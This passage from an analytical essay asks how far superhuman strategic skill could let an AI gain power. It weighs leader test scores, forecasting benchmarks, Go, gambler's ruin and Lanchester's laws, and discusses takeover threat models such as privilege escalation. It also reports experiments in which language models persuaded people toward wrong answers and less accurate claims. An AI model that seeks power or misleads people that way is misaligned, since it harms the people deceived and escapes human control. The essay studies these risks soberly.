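| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
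| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |

Doctors outscored every group of leaders on the written test, yet chief executives of the larger companies earned three times as much. If those executives had all come from the top 0.1%, their average score would have been 9. Barak and Edelman think leaders score lower because their decisions have long time horizons, and extra analysis helps less over long periods.

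The same data show that ability helps people rise. Candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.5 and councillors 5.9, and the averages rise again for mayors and for members of parliament. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Family background explains only part of this, because councillors' lead over their own siblings was about 70% as large as their lead over the general population. Dal Bó and colleagues had reason from economic theory to expect the opposite, since able people give up better-paid careers to enter politics.

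### How clever should we expect leaders to be?

Barak and Edelman's standard is too strict, because leaders would all come from the top 0.1% only if almost nothing besides the intelligence that tests measure decided who led. If luck, ambition and upbringing also matter, leaders will have fairly ordinary test scores even when intelligence helps. Income data allow a rough estimate of how ordinary those scores would be.

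Grace cites a finding that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with an average IQ, and treats it as a sign that intelligence is not an overwhelming advantage. The figure comes from economist Jay Zagorsky's study of 7,403 people. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that he found no strong link between intelligence and total wealth. The wealth finding may matter more than the income finding, because wealth can buy companies and fund campaigns. But a sample of this size would include only about seven of the richest 0.1%. Zagorsky also compared people in similar circumstances, which may hide whether intelligence helped them reach those circumstances.

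According to a textbook published by Macmillan, the correlation between intelligence scores and later income was 0.30 in one dataset. Suppose that ability and income (on a suitable scale) both follow bell curves with this correlation. Someone who earns more than 99.9% of the population is 3.09 standard deviations above average in income. We should then expect their ability to be 0.30 × 3.09 = 0.93 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 82% of people.

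Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found almost exactly this with the same Swedish tests. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above 10 billion kronor) earned more than 99.9% of the population and had a higher cognitive score than 83% of it. The correlation between income and cognitive score would have to be about 0.97 for the expected score at that income to reach Barak and Edelman's three standard deviations.

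In this simple model, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 1 in 220 chance of reaching the top 0.1% of incomes, compared with about 1 in 1,700 for a person of average intelligence. The first chance is more than seven times the second but still below 0.5%. The return is about 1 unit of log-odds per standard deviation of IQ, which can't be compared with the returns in Readings A and B because their units of skill were invented.

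There are also far more clever people than top jobs. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive score, interview score and height into a single measure, weighted by how well each predicted who became a chief executive. The interview got 58% of the weight, the cognitive test 31% and height 12%. More than 60,000 men did better on this measure than the median chief executive of a large company. Some preferred medicine or research, but for every one running a large company, more than 100 were in lower management. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers didn't want the top job.

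American executives may be more highly selected for ability than Swedish ones. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.6% of the chief executives of the 500 largest US companies attended universities whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. In Sweden, only 17% of large-company chief executives were in the top 4%. But a famous university also provides contacts and prestige, so attendance is a less direct measure of ability than a test score.

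Researchers disagree about whether earnings keep rising with cognitive ability among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that wages rose strongly with ability overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relationship instead becomes steeper near the top, and Adams and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship among chief executives. The plateau is therefore too uncertain to support the claim that extra intelligence stops helping beyond some level.

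### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that people mix up two ideas of intelligence. If it means the ability to achieve goals in many areas, he argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He suggests that extreme power may be less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. Swedish chief executives, however, stand out more for intelligence than for height. The median one at a large company was taller than 74% of men but scored higher than 83% on intelligence tests. But these executives have far less power than the leader of a superpower, so the same may not be true of extreme power.

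Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions because these games isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he claims that training AI to be good at tasks such as coding does little to produce them.

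This explains what a president's power consists of, but it does less to explain how one person rather than another became president. Authority and trust are resources, and winning them takes strategic skill. Stalin, for example, used his control of appointments in the Communist Party to fill it with supporters, and defeated rivals such as Trotsky who were more famous and probably better with abstract ideas. His career suggests that book learning does little to win power, but it gives little reason to think the same of strategic skill.

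Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, but that national average IQ is strongly correlated with how well nations do. He attributes this to spillovers, since people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can build things like semiconductors together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink them.

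The contrast between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks that people benefit from their neighbours' intelligence. Averaging over millions of people cancels out their individual luck, so the correlation between national averages can be much stronger than the one between individuals even without any such benefit. It would be better evidence if an extra IQ point went with a larger gain in income between countries than within them. Even then, some of the causation runs the other way, because wealth pays for schools and health care that raise test scores. Trevithick's story does show that an inventor's work can make a country powerful without making the inventor powerful.

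One reader of Patel's essay replied that societies have to combine the talents of different people, and that power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. A single AI might have both a physicist's understanding of technology and a politician's understanding of people, and could run as thousands of cooperating copies. If so, the fact that physicists don't rule would be weak evidence about how much power such an AI could gain.

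### Locks and keys

The online essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes much human power as "keyholder" power, which people gather by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A billionaire's signature moves money because banks and companies have agreed to act on it, whereas a cleverer person who wrote the same signature would be committing forgery. Aristocratic manners and even skill at golf can work in the same way, by marking a person as someone other powerful people will deal with.

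In computing, privilege escalation means gaining access that the owner of a system didn't intend to give. The essay suggests that intelligence works like this in society, by helping people gain power that nobody meant to give them. But it is usually easier to gain power if you already have some, so intelligent outsiders start at a disadvantage. Voters may also avoid an obvious schemer, because they can more easily check that a leader who follows simple principles will serve their interests.

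The orders Pizarro gave through the captive Atahualpa are an example of privilege escalation. This method works only as long as people obey, as the Aztec revolt against Cortés shows.

The essay's author expects a sufficiently superior intelligence to be capable of sudden jumps in power, but isn't sure that any individual has made so drastic a jump since humans began to allocate resources by privilege. The author also thinks such jumps may get harder as people restrict access to more of the world and secure it better. The author suspects bias on both sides. World leaders have seen how hard it is for very clever people to gain access, and may wrongly assume that the same would be true of a vastly more intelligent AI. Self-taught researchers who worry about AI may underrate how much access matters because they have had so little of it.

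### What the tests leave out

The conscripts' written test measures general intelligence, which probably helps with strategy but isn't the same as strategic skill. It doesn't test whether a man can outmaneuver an opponent, win over allies or keep up a plan for ten years. The leadership interview comes closer to measuring political skill, but it mainly assesses character, and its correlation with the cognitive score is only 0.34. The men also took the tests decades before most of them could have led anything, so the scores leave out experience, which may have been the conquistadors' main strategic advantage.

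Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They agree that intelligence is more than IQ, but argue that AI's main advantage would be processing large amounts of information quickly, an ability that IQ approximates in humans. If they are right, the Swedish scores roughly measure the relevant ability. But they are predicting what AI will be good at, and an AI that also learned to negotiate and build coalitions would have advantages that these scores don't capture.

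They also doubt that companies would do much better with smarter chief executives, because companies already pay enough that they would presumably have hired smarter ones if it helped. That assumes boards can recognise the ability that matters. Adams and colleagues found that executives who moved between companies took distinctive policies with them, but cognitive score, interview score and height explained almost none of the differences. Executives with higher cognitive scores had slightly worse operating results, perhaps because struggling companies look harder for talent.

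Leaders can also hire people who are cleverer than they are. Franklin Roosevelt didn't need to understand nuclear physics to approve the atomic bomb project. If two rival leaders have equally good advisers, the difference in their own intelligence may hardly matter. So a leader's personal intelligence could add little power even if the strategic skill of the leader's whole team adds a lot.

### Beyond the human range

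All this evidence comes from within the human range of ability, but Grace uses chess to argue that this range is wider than people often assume. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while estimates of the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random vary from 400 to 2,800 points. The differences among humans therefore look large compared with the gap between amateur and random play.

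The chess figures do refute the claim that people are all about equally capable. A player 2,000 points behind has an expected score of about 1 in 100,000. Stockfish's 706-point lead over Carlsen is about a third of the human range, so in chess, games between people are a good guide to how much a lead that large matters. If people differed as much in political strategy, and if skill decided political contests as reliably as it decides chess games, the best strategists should win power very regularly. But much of the range in chess comes from practice, because the weakest players have hardly studied the game. Politicians have no comparable ratings, so we don't know how widely they differ in strategic skill or how often the better strategist wins.

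Human data are weak evidence about the effects of much larger gaps in intelligence. If the income model's straight line continued to ten standard deviations above the average, a person at that level would have about a 46% chance of reaching the top 0.1% of incomes, even though the correlation is still only 0.30. But there is no good reason to trust the line that far. It might flatten as the gains from better strategy ran out, or steepen as plans became possible that no human could think of or carry out. A place in the top 0.1% of incomes is also far from strategic dominance. General intelligence has a positive but modest return for people seeking power, which is a good reason to doubt that a slightly cleverer AI would win on intelligence alone, but the return to strategic skill far above the human range could be much higher or lower.

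## How far above the human level can strategy go?

An AI can outperform the best human strategists only by as much as their strategy can be improved. People make avoidable errors in forecasts and wars, but some of their failures may come from the task itself and be unavoidable for any strategist.

### Tasks with room above humans and tasks without

Grace describes several kinds of task in which a machine could not do much better than people. In some, people know what the best performance looks like and already get close to it, as with solving a Rubik's cube reliably. In others, people have already gained most of the possible value. Grace reckons that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so a machine might improve them faster than human designers do, but it could not make them twice as good. Other tasks quickly become too hard for anyone. For example, an AI probably can't predict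 the weather much further ahead than people can.

Grace expects more room above the human level where thinking time limits the work, and where theory suggests that perfect performance is far better than anything yet seen, as may be true of chess. She also expects it where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that machines would beat people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in mind. Grace notices that she thinks about macroeconomics mostly by using her intuitions about water. Finally, she expects more room in contests, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's.

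Strategy has features of both groups. Leaders think slowly, reason by loose analogy with earlier crises and face opponents, which suggests room for improvement. But their plans depend on how millions of people react over many years, so part of the task may be impossible for anyone. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above the human level in the areas that matter, but she calls it an open question.

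### Why foresight runs out

Barak and Edelman suspect that long-term strategy leaves little room to improve on humans, because extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon grows. They compare it to meteorology, where heavy computation improves forecasts days to weeks ahead but adds little beyond that range. Tetlock likewise advises forecasters to skip questions they can settle with a rule of thumb and questions nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

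They conclude that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can assess a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.

Barak and Edelman don't claim that politics and business meet the formal definition of chaos, only that small differences at the start can become large ones later. The mathematics of chaos still gives a useful idea of what this would mean. Suppose a planner's picture of the world contains an initial error e₀, which grows to e₀ × exp(λt) after a time t. The rate λ measures how fast errors grow. If the planner can tolerate an error of E, the forecast stays useful until the error reaches E, and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

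horizon = (1/λ) × ln(E / e₀)

If errors double every month, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. The horizons below assume a tolerated error of 50%.

| Initial error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 months |
| 1% | 5.6 months |
| 0.1% | 9.0 months |
| 0.01% | 12.3 months |

Each tenfold improvement in knowledge extends foresight by the same 3.3 months. To see five years ahead, a planner who started with an error of 1% would have to make that error about 23 million billion times smaller. If long-term strategy requires such foresight, humans and AI both fall far short, and the difference between them hardly matters.

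However, nobody has measured λ for politics. If errors double every year instead of every month, tenfold better knowledge extends the forecast by 3.3 years. The rate also differs from one question to another. A statistician can estimate how many thirty-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because most of them are already ten, but can't predict which party will be in government then. A good strategist can build a plan on the more predictable facts. Albuquerque could plan a campaign for the ports of the Indian Ocean years ahead partly because straits and harbours stay where they are. Powerful parties can also slow the growth of errors by using contracts, laws and treaties to make other people's behaviour more predictable.

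One reader replied to Barak and Edelman that their essay would have to show that every elaborate plan fails, because an AI needs only one that works. A mostly unpredictable world could indeed contain a few predictable routes to power, but the AI would also have to recognise which plan would work without being able to test any of them first.

### Reaching a distant goal without seeing it clearly

The planner in the example could correct its course as it goes, much as a cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble without forecasting every bump. Suppose it measures the situation again every month, with the same 1% error, and can adjust its course each time. The error grows to 2% during the month, then returns to 1%. After five years it is still no more than 2%, whereas a planner who fixed everything at the start was lost within six months. With weekly corrections, the error would never go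 much above 1.2%.

Skill in this kind of strategy means noticing changes early, understanding them and responding quickly. Governments and companies also steer by feedback, so an AI gains a lead only if it does this better than they do. Fast software might well do it better than a committee that meets once a month. Feedback is much less useful when the results arrive late or when nobody can reverse the decision, as with starting a war.

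A strategist can also choose a plan that works in many futures. Suppose four futures are equally likely. A bold plan gains 10 units in one of them and nothing in the others, so it gains 2.5 on average. A cautious plan gains 4 in all of them. The cautious plan is better on average unless the future that favours the bold one becomes more than 40% likely. Money, allies and secure communications would help in almost any future, so a party could build them up for years while predicting very little.

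Scientists also pursue distant goals without knowing the route in detail. Another reader of the essay mentioned the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It was not at all obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Barak and Edelman are probably right about strategies that depend on a long chain of predicted moves, but long-term strategies don't have to depend on one.

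### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor turned their doubts about how far AI can surpass humans into two testable predictions. The first was that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The second was that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

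Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that trained forecasters are probably close to the irreducible error, the part that remains however well someone uses the available information. This corresponds to the p(1 − p) term in the formula for the Brier score. The irreducible error can shrink, for example when better polls make elections more predictable, but those polls would help people as well as AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that huge amounts of computation don't improve forecasting as they do chess, so a trained team with simple tools can get nearly all the achievable accuracy. Narayanan lists writing as another task where the limits on human performance are not computational, and he calls its limits intrinsic.

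The blogger Scott Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends more on knowledge, training and tools, including AI, than on biology. This answers the argument from evolution well, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that can consult the best AI forecaster can copy its answers and never fall behind. The prediction is informative only if the team's tools stay simple, as its original wording suggests.

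Narayanan told EFF, a digital rights organisation, that most real-world tasks differ from chess, where programs caught up with the best humans and soon became vastly better, at first simply because hardware improved. The important evidence about forecasting is therefore how AI performs after it catches up with the best humans.

### AI catches up at short-range forecasting

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's test, has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated records, such as share prices and counts of violent conflicts. "Market questions" are taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and more often concern one-off events.

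The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Overall, its accuracy was not significantly different from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). On a preliminary ranking that used only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

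Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The institute adjusts statistically for the change in questions, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but its objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams, which ForecastBench did not test.

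Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems largely repeat market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on US interest rates, an AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning cited market data. Superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is very weak evidence that 100% was the better estimate. Copying is a more serious problem, because an AI that copies human forecasts could match people without being able to surpass them.

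The forecasting platform Metaculus has made a more recent comparison. In each tournament, ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, answer some of the same questions as AI bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared the two groups on 99 questions about events between January and May 2026. A typical question in the tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, Metaculus compared the Pros' median forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions.

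For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The summer result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval: −21.8 to −0.7 |
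| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval: −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval: −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval: −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval: −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 would mean 0.3% less. The bots went from clearly worse to practically level in about a year. The spring interval rules out a large bot lead on questions like these, since even its upper end would mean only about 2.4% more probability for the true outcome.

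The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten still did so in summer. Using more bots did not make up for the lack of better ones, because the combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes that AI held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer tournament, including first. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks judgment matters less than he believed, because people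 often use it in place of research that would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, for example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

This speed advantage counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that computation can't make a decisive difference in forecasting, and so do trading profits. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. With fair bets and no skill, the chance of doing this is at most about 1 in 57,000. Even allowing for the many people who trade on Kalshi, luck is not a very convincing explanation. But the AI was trading against anyone who used the market, and it may have profited from reacting quickly to news, so its profits don't show that it can forecast better than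 a trained team that has time to think.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, since AI has matched the best human teams on Metaculus without meaningfully outperforming them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* may still be right that the prediction will soon fail. If the bots' scores stay near zero while AI systems improve in other ways, that will be evidence that both humans and AI are near the irreducible error, provided the bots aren't just copying human forecasts. If the scores rise to 10 or 20, that will show that human forecasters had a good deal of room to improve.

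All these results concern fairly short horizons. Metaculus questions resolve within months, and Barak and Edelman accept that AI may do very well over that period. Testing their claim about long-term planning would require forecasts over five or ten years, so today's systems would be obsolete before anyone could score their forecasts.

### Persuasion

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, about persuasion, looks weaker. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested it fairly directly in 2025 with an online quiz in which participants earned money for correct answers. Either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade each participant to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders had a financial incentive to succeed, but Claude succeeded more often, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. Participants earned less when Claude argued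 for wrong answers.

These participants acted against their own interests only because the AI misled them about the facts. Getting someone to hand over their savings, or a minister to give up an army, would be much harder. The human persuaders also weren't trained professionals working as a team, so the experiment doesn't fully meet the terms of the prediction.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments in Britain, also published in 2025, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The most effective methods worked largely by adding more factual claims, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate. These gains suggest that ordinary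 chatbots were much less persuasive than AI can be. But the experiments measured the opinions people stated after a conversation, and changing those is far from controlling what people do.

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since a clever adult can struggle to talk a child out of a toy. The quiz is reasonable evidence against the general claim, but their example may still apply to people who know what they want and have no reason to listen.

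### Work that is hard to score

Forecasting is unusual among strategic skills because events eventually settle every question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. In their own project, they asked frontier AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

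METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar difference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they were still improving rapidly at coding tasks. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder because success may be unclear for years.

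Choosing a national strategy is one of the most open-ended kinds of work, so AI's success at forecasting is weak evidence of how well it would choose a plan. But there could still be a lot of room above the human level even if AI starts slowly. Developers may struggle to train AI at open-ended strategy because the feedback is poor, which is also why humans have struggled to learn it. If so, strategy could be both where humans fall furthest short and where AI takes longest to overtake them.

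### What Go professionals had missed

Go is one of the few strategic contests where researchers could measure how far experts fell short. Professionals had studied it full time for generations, with a clear result after every game. After 2016, they could also learn from programs that played much better than they did.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used one such program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's move. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these were more often good than before.

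Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves by professional players from around the time a strong Go program became publicly available. Play improved most early in the game, where the consequences of a move are hardest to work out. Players made fewer and smaller errors, and younger players improved more than older ones.

Human brains did not improve in those few years, so professionals must have been missing knowledge they could use. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that biology doesn't fix the level of human performance. It is also good evidence that a whole profession can be well below the limit without knowing by how much. Professionals could not match the programs even after learning from them, so the room for improvement was larger than the improvement they made.

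War and politics offer fewer attempts and more ambiguous results than Go, so people have probably discovered even less of what a perfect strategist would know. But a perfect strategist might not do much better than they do. Each Go move produces exactly one position, and a good plan can still pay off a hundred moves later. In politics, an equally long plan may fail because of an election result or an illness that nobody could have foreseen.

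### Being better and being ahead

A Go professional who improves won't win more games if every opponent improves by the same amount, because winning depends on relative rather than absolute skill. Grace makes a similar point about competitive tasks. If AI produced brilliant prosecutors and equally brilliant defence lawyers, the courts might convict about as many people as before.

The distinction also means that low headroom is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and one who knows the true chance scores 0.24, an improvement of only 4%. But if the better-informed trader can buy a contract for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens, the average profit is 10 cents, or 20% of the price. Almost all the forecasting error was irreducible, but eliminating the small reducible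 part was worth a lot against an opponent who hadn't done so. The other trader can stop betting, though, while a country facing a better-informed invader can't withdraw so easily.

An AI's relative gain would also depend on how quickly people could learn from it. Shin and colleagues (2021) found that Go professionals did not improve much just from seeing AlphaGo's moves, but did improve after public programs let them see the calculations behind the moves. People competing with an AI strategist might likewise need access to its reasoning, and an AI trying to beat them would have little reason to provide it.

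## When does a small advantage in skill become decisive?

The better-informed trader in the last example makes money reliably only over many bets, because a single bet with a 60% chance of winning still loses two times in five. Similarly, a small lead in strategic skill rarely settles a single contest, so its value depends on how many contests there are and how much each side can lose in each.

### Many small contests

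The gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability, makes this question precise. Two parties hold N units of resources between them, and the first starts with i of them. They compete for one unit at a time until one party holds everything. The first party wins each contest with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives in a few steps the first party's chance of ending with everything.

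Call this chance P(i) for a party that holds i units. After one contest it will hold either i + 1 units or i − 1, so

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

Because p + q = 1, we can replace the left side with p × P(i) + q × P(i). Rearranging then gives

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i − 1))

Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to the party's chance as the unit before it. A party with nothing has no chance, so the first unit adds P(1), the second adds (q/p) × P(1), and so on. The first i units together add

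P(i) = P(1) × (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − q/p)

A party with all N units has already won, so P(N) = 1. This tells us what P(1) must be, and substituting it gives the formula:

P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

If the contests are even, every unit adds the same amount and the chance is simply i/N.

A party that holds 10 of 100 units therefore has a 10% chance if it has no edge. If it wins 52% of the contests, its chance is 55%. In chess, an expected score of 52% corresponds to a lead of about 14 Elo points, compared with Stockfish's lead of 706 over Carlsen. In the first section's model, winning 52% of contests instead of 50% adds 0.08 to the log-odds of winning one contest but 2.4 to the log-odds of winning everything, thirty times as much. The return to skill therefore depends partly on how a conflict is organised, and for the same two parties, Reading A could hold in one kind of conflict and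 Reading B in another.

The opponent's resources hardly affect the more skilled party's chance of survival. Even against an opponent with unlimited resources, that party would have a 55% chance of never being ruined. Its own reserves matter far more. If it starts with 1 unit instead of 10, its chance is only about 8%, because it loses that unit in the first contest 48% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the threshold for dominance in the first section, a party must win about 57% of the contests if it starts with 10 units and about 95% if it starts with 1.

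### A few large contests

The result is very different if the stakes are large. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist compares small fixed stakes with "bold play", in which a gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The table shows the results for a party that starts with 10 of the 100 units and has a 52% chance of winning each contest.

| Stake in each contest | Chance of ending with everything | Average number of contests |
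|---|---|---|
| Half a unit | 80% | 3,490 |
| 1 unit | 55% | 1,130 |
| 2 units | 34% | 295 |
| 5 units | 19% | 43 |
| 10 units | 14% | 10 |
| As much as possible | 12% | 2 |

With the largest stakes, skill raises the party's chance of winning only from 10% to 12%. Two contests are too few for luck to average out, but over a thousand contests an edge of this size usually shows in the results.

The less skilled side therefore has the opposite interest. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, gives the example of American roulette, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. A gambler who tries to turn 50 units into 100 by betting one unit at a time goes broke 99.5% of the time. A gambler who stakes all 50 at once goes broke only 52.6% of the time. A large power that suspects its small rival of being the better strategist should likewise try to settle the matter in one big contest.

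In *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005), both players choose their stakes. In one version, a player's chance of winning a round is that player's share of the total stake, except that a penalty reduces the disadvantaged player's chance. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the disadvantaged player stakes everything in every round and the favoured player stakes one unit.

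Suppose the penalty leaves the disadvantaged player with a 48% chance when the stakes are equal, and that this player holds 90 of the 100 units. If both players staked one unit at a time, the favoured player would win everything 55% of the time, as before. If the disadvantaged player stakes all 90, the favoured player's chance of winning everything falls to 40%, because the favoured player loses nearly every round, although one win ends the game. A larger opponent can therefore reduce the value of a small edge by raising the stakes, though 40% is still four times the favoured player's chance without the edge.

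Playing for small stakes also takes time. The 1,130 contests would take about three years if they were daily trades and about 4,500 years if they were elections held every four years.

### Numbers against quality

In gambler's ruin, the parties meet one unit at a time, but in a real conflict the larger side can often send several units against one. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how much this advantage affects the outcome. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let α and β be their effectiveness, meaning the rate at which one unit can destroy enemy units.

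If every unit can aim at a target and switch to another after destroying it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Under the square law, αA² − βB² stays constant during the fight, so side A wins if αA² is larger than βB². A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective to match its opponent.

If the two sides fire into an area without seeing their targets, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit:

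dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB

Now αA − βB stays constant, which is the linear law, and the outnumbered side needs units only three times as effective. The same holds if the terrain forces the two sides to fight one against one, because the larger group's extra members have to wait their turn. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* similarly suggests that individual fighting ability may decide a series of duels between animals, but that numbers can matter disproportionately when the larger group gangs up on isolated opponents.

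The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) applies the square law to the RAND Corporation's simulations of an air war over Taiwan. American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, but after missile strikes on their bases, China flew 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day. China won many of the simulations. Under the square law, a 3.7 to 1 advantage in numbers is equivalent to an advantage of about 14 to 1 in quality, more than enough to outweigh 4.7. Under the linear law, the better aircraft would have won.

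Real battles fit both laws poorly. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of who won. She also estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law, and got −0.59. Taken literally, that would mean troops become deadlier as their numbers fall. An earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had found similar values.

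Better data have not done much to support Lanchester's laws. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used detailed daily records of two huge Second World War battles and found that none of the basic laws fitted well or consistently beat the others. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) could fit the square law to the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War only by splitting it into three battles, and a model with constant casualties fitted just as well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on its historical data, none of which established the square law. Some studies have found a reasonable fit, such as an early one of American casualties on Iwo Jima.

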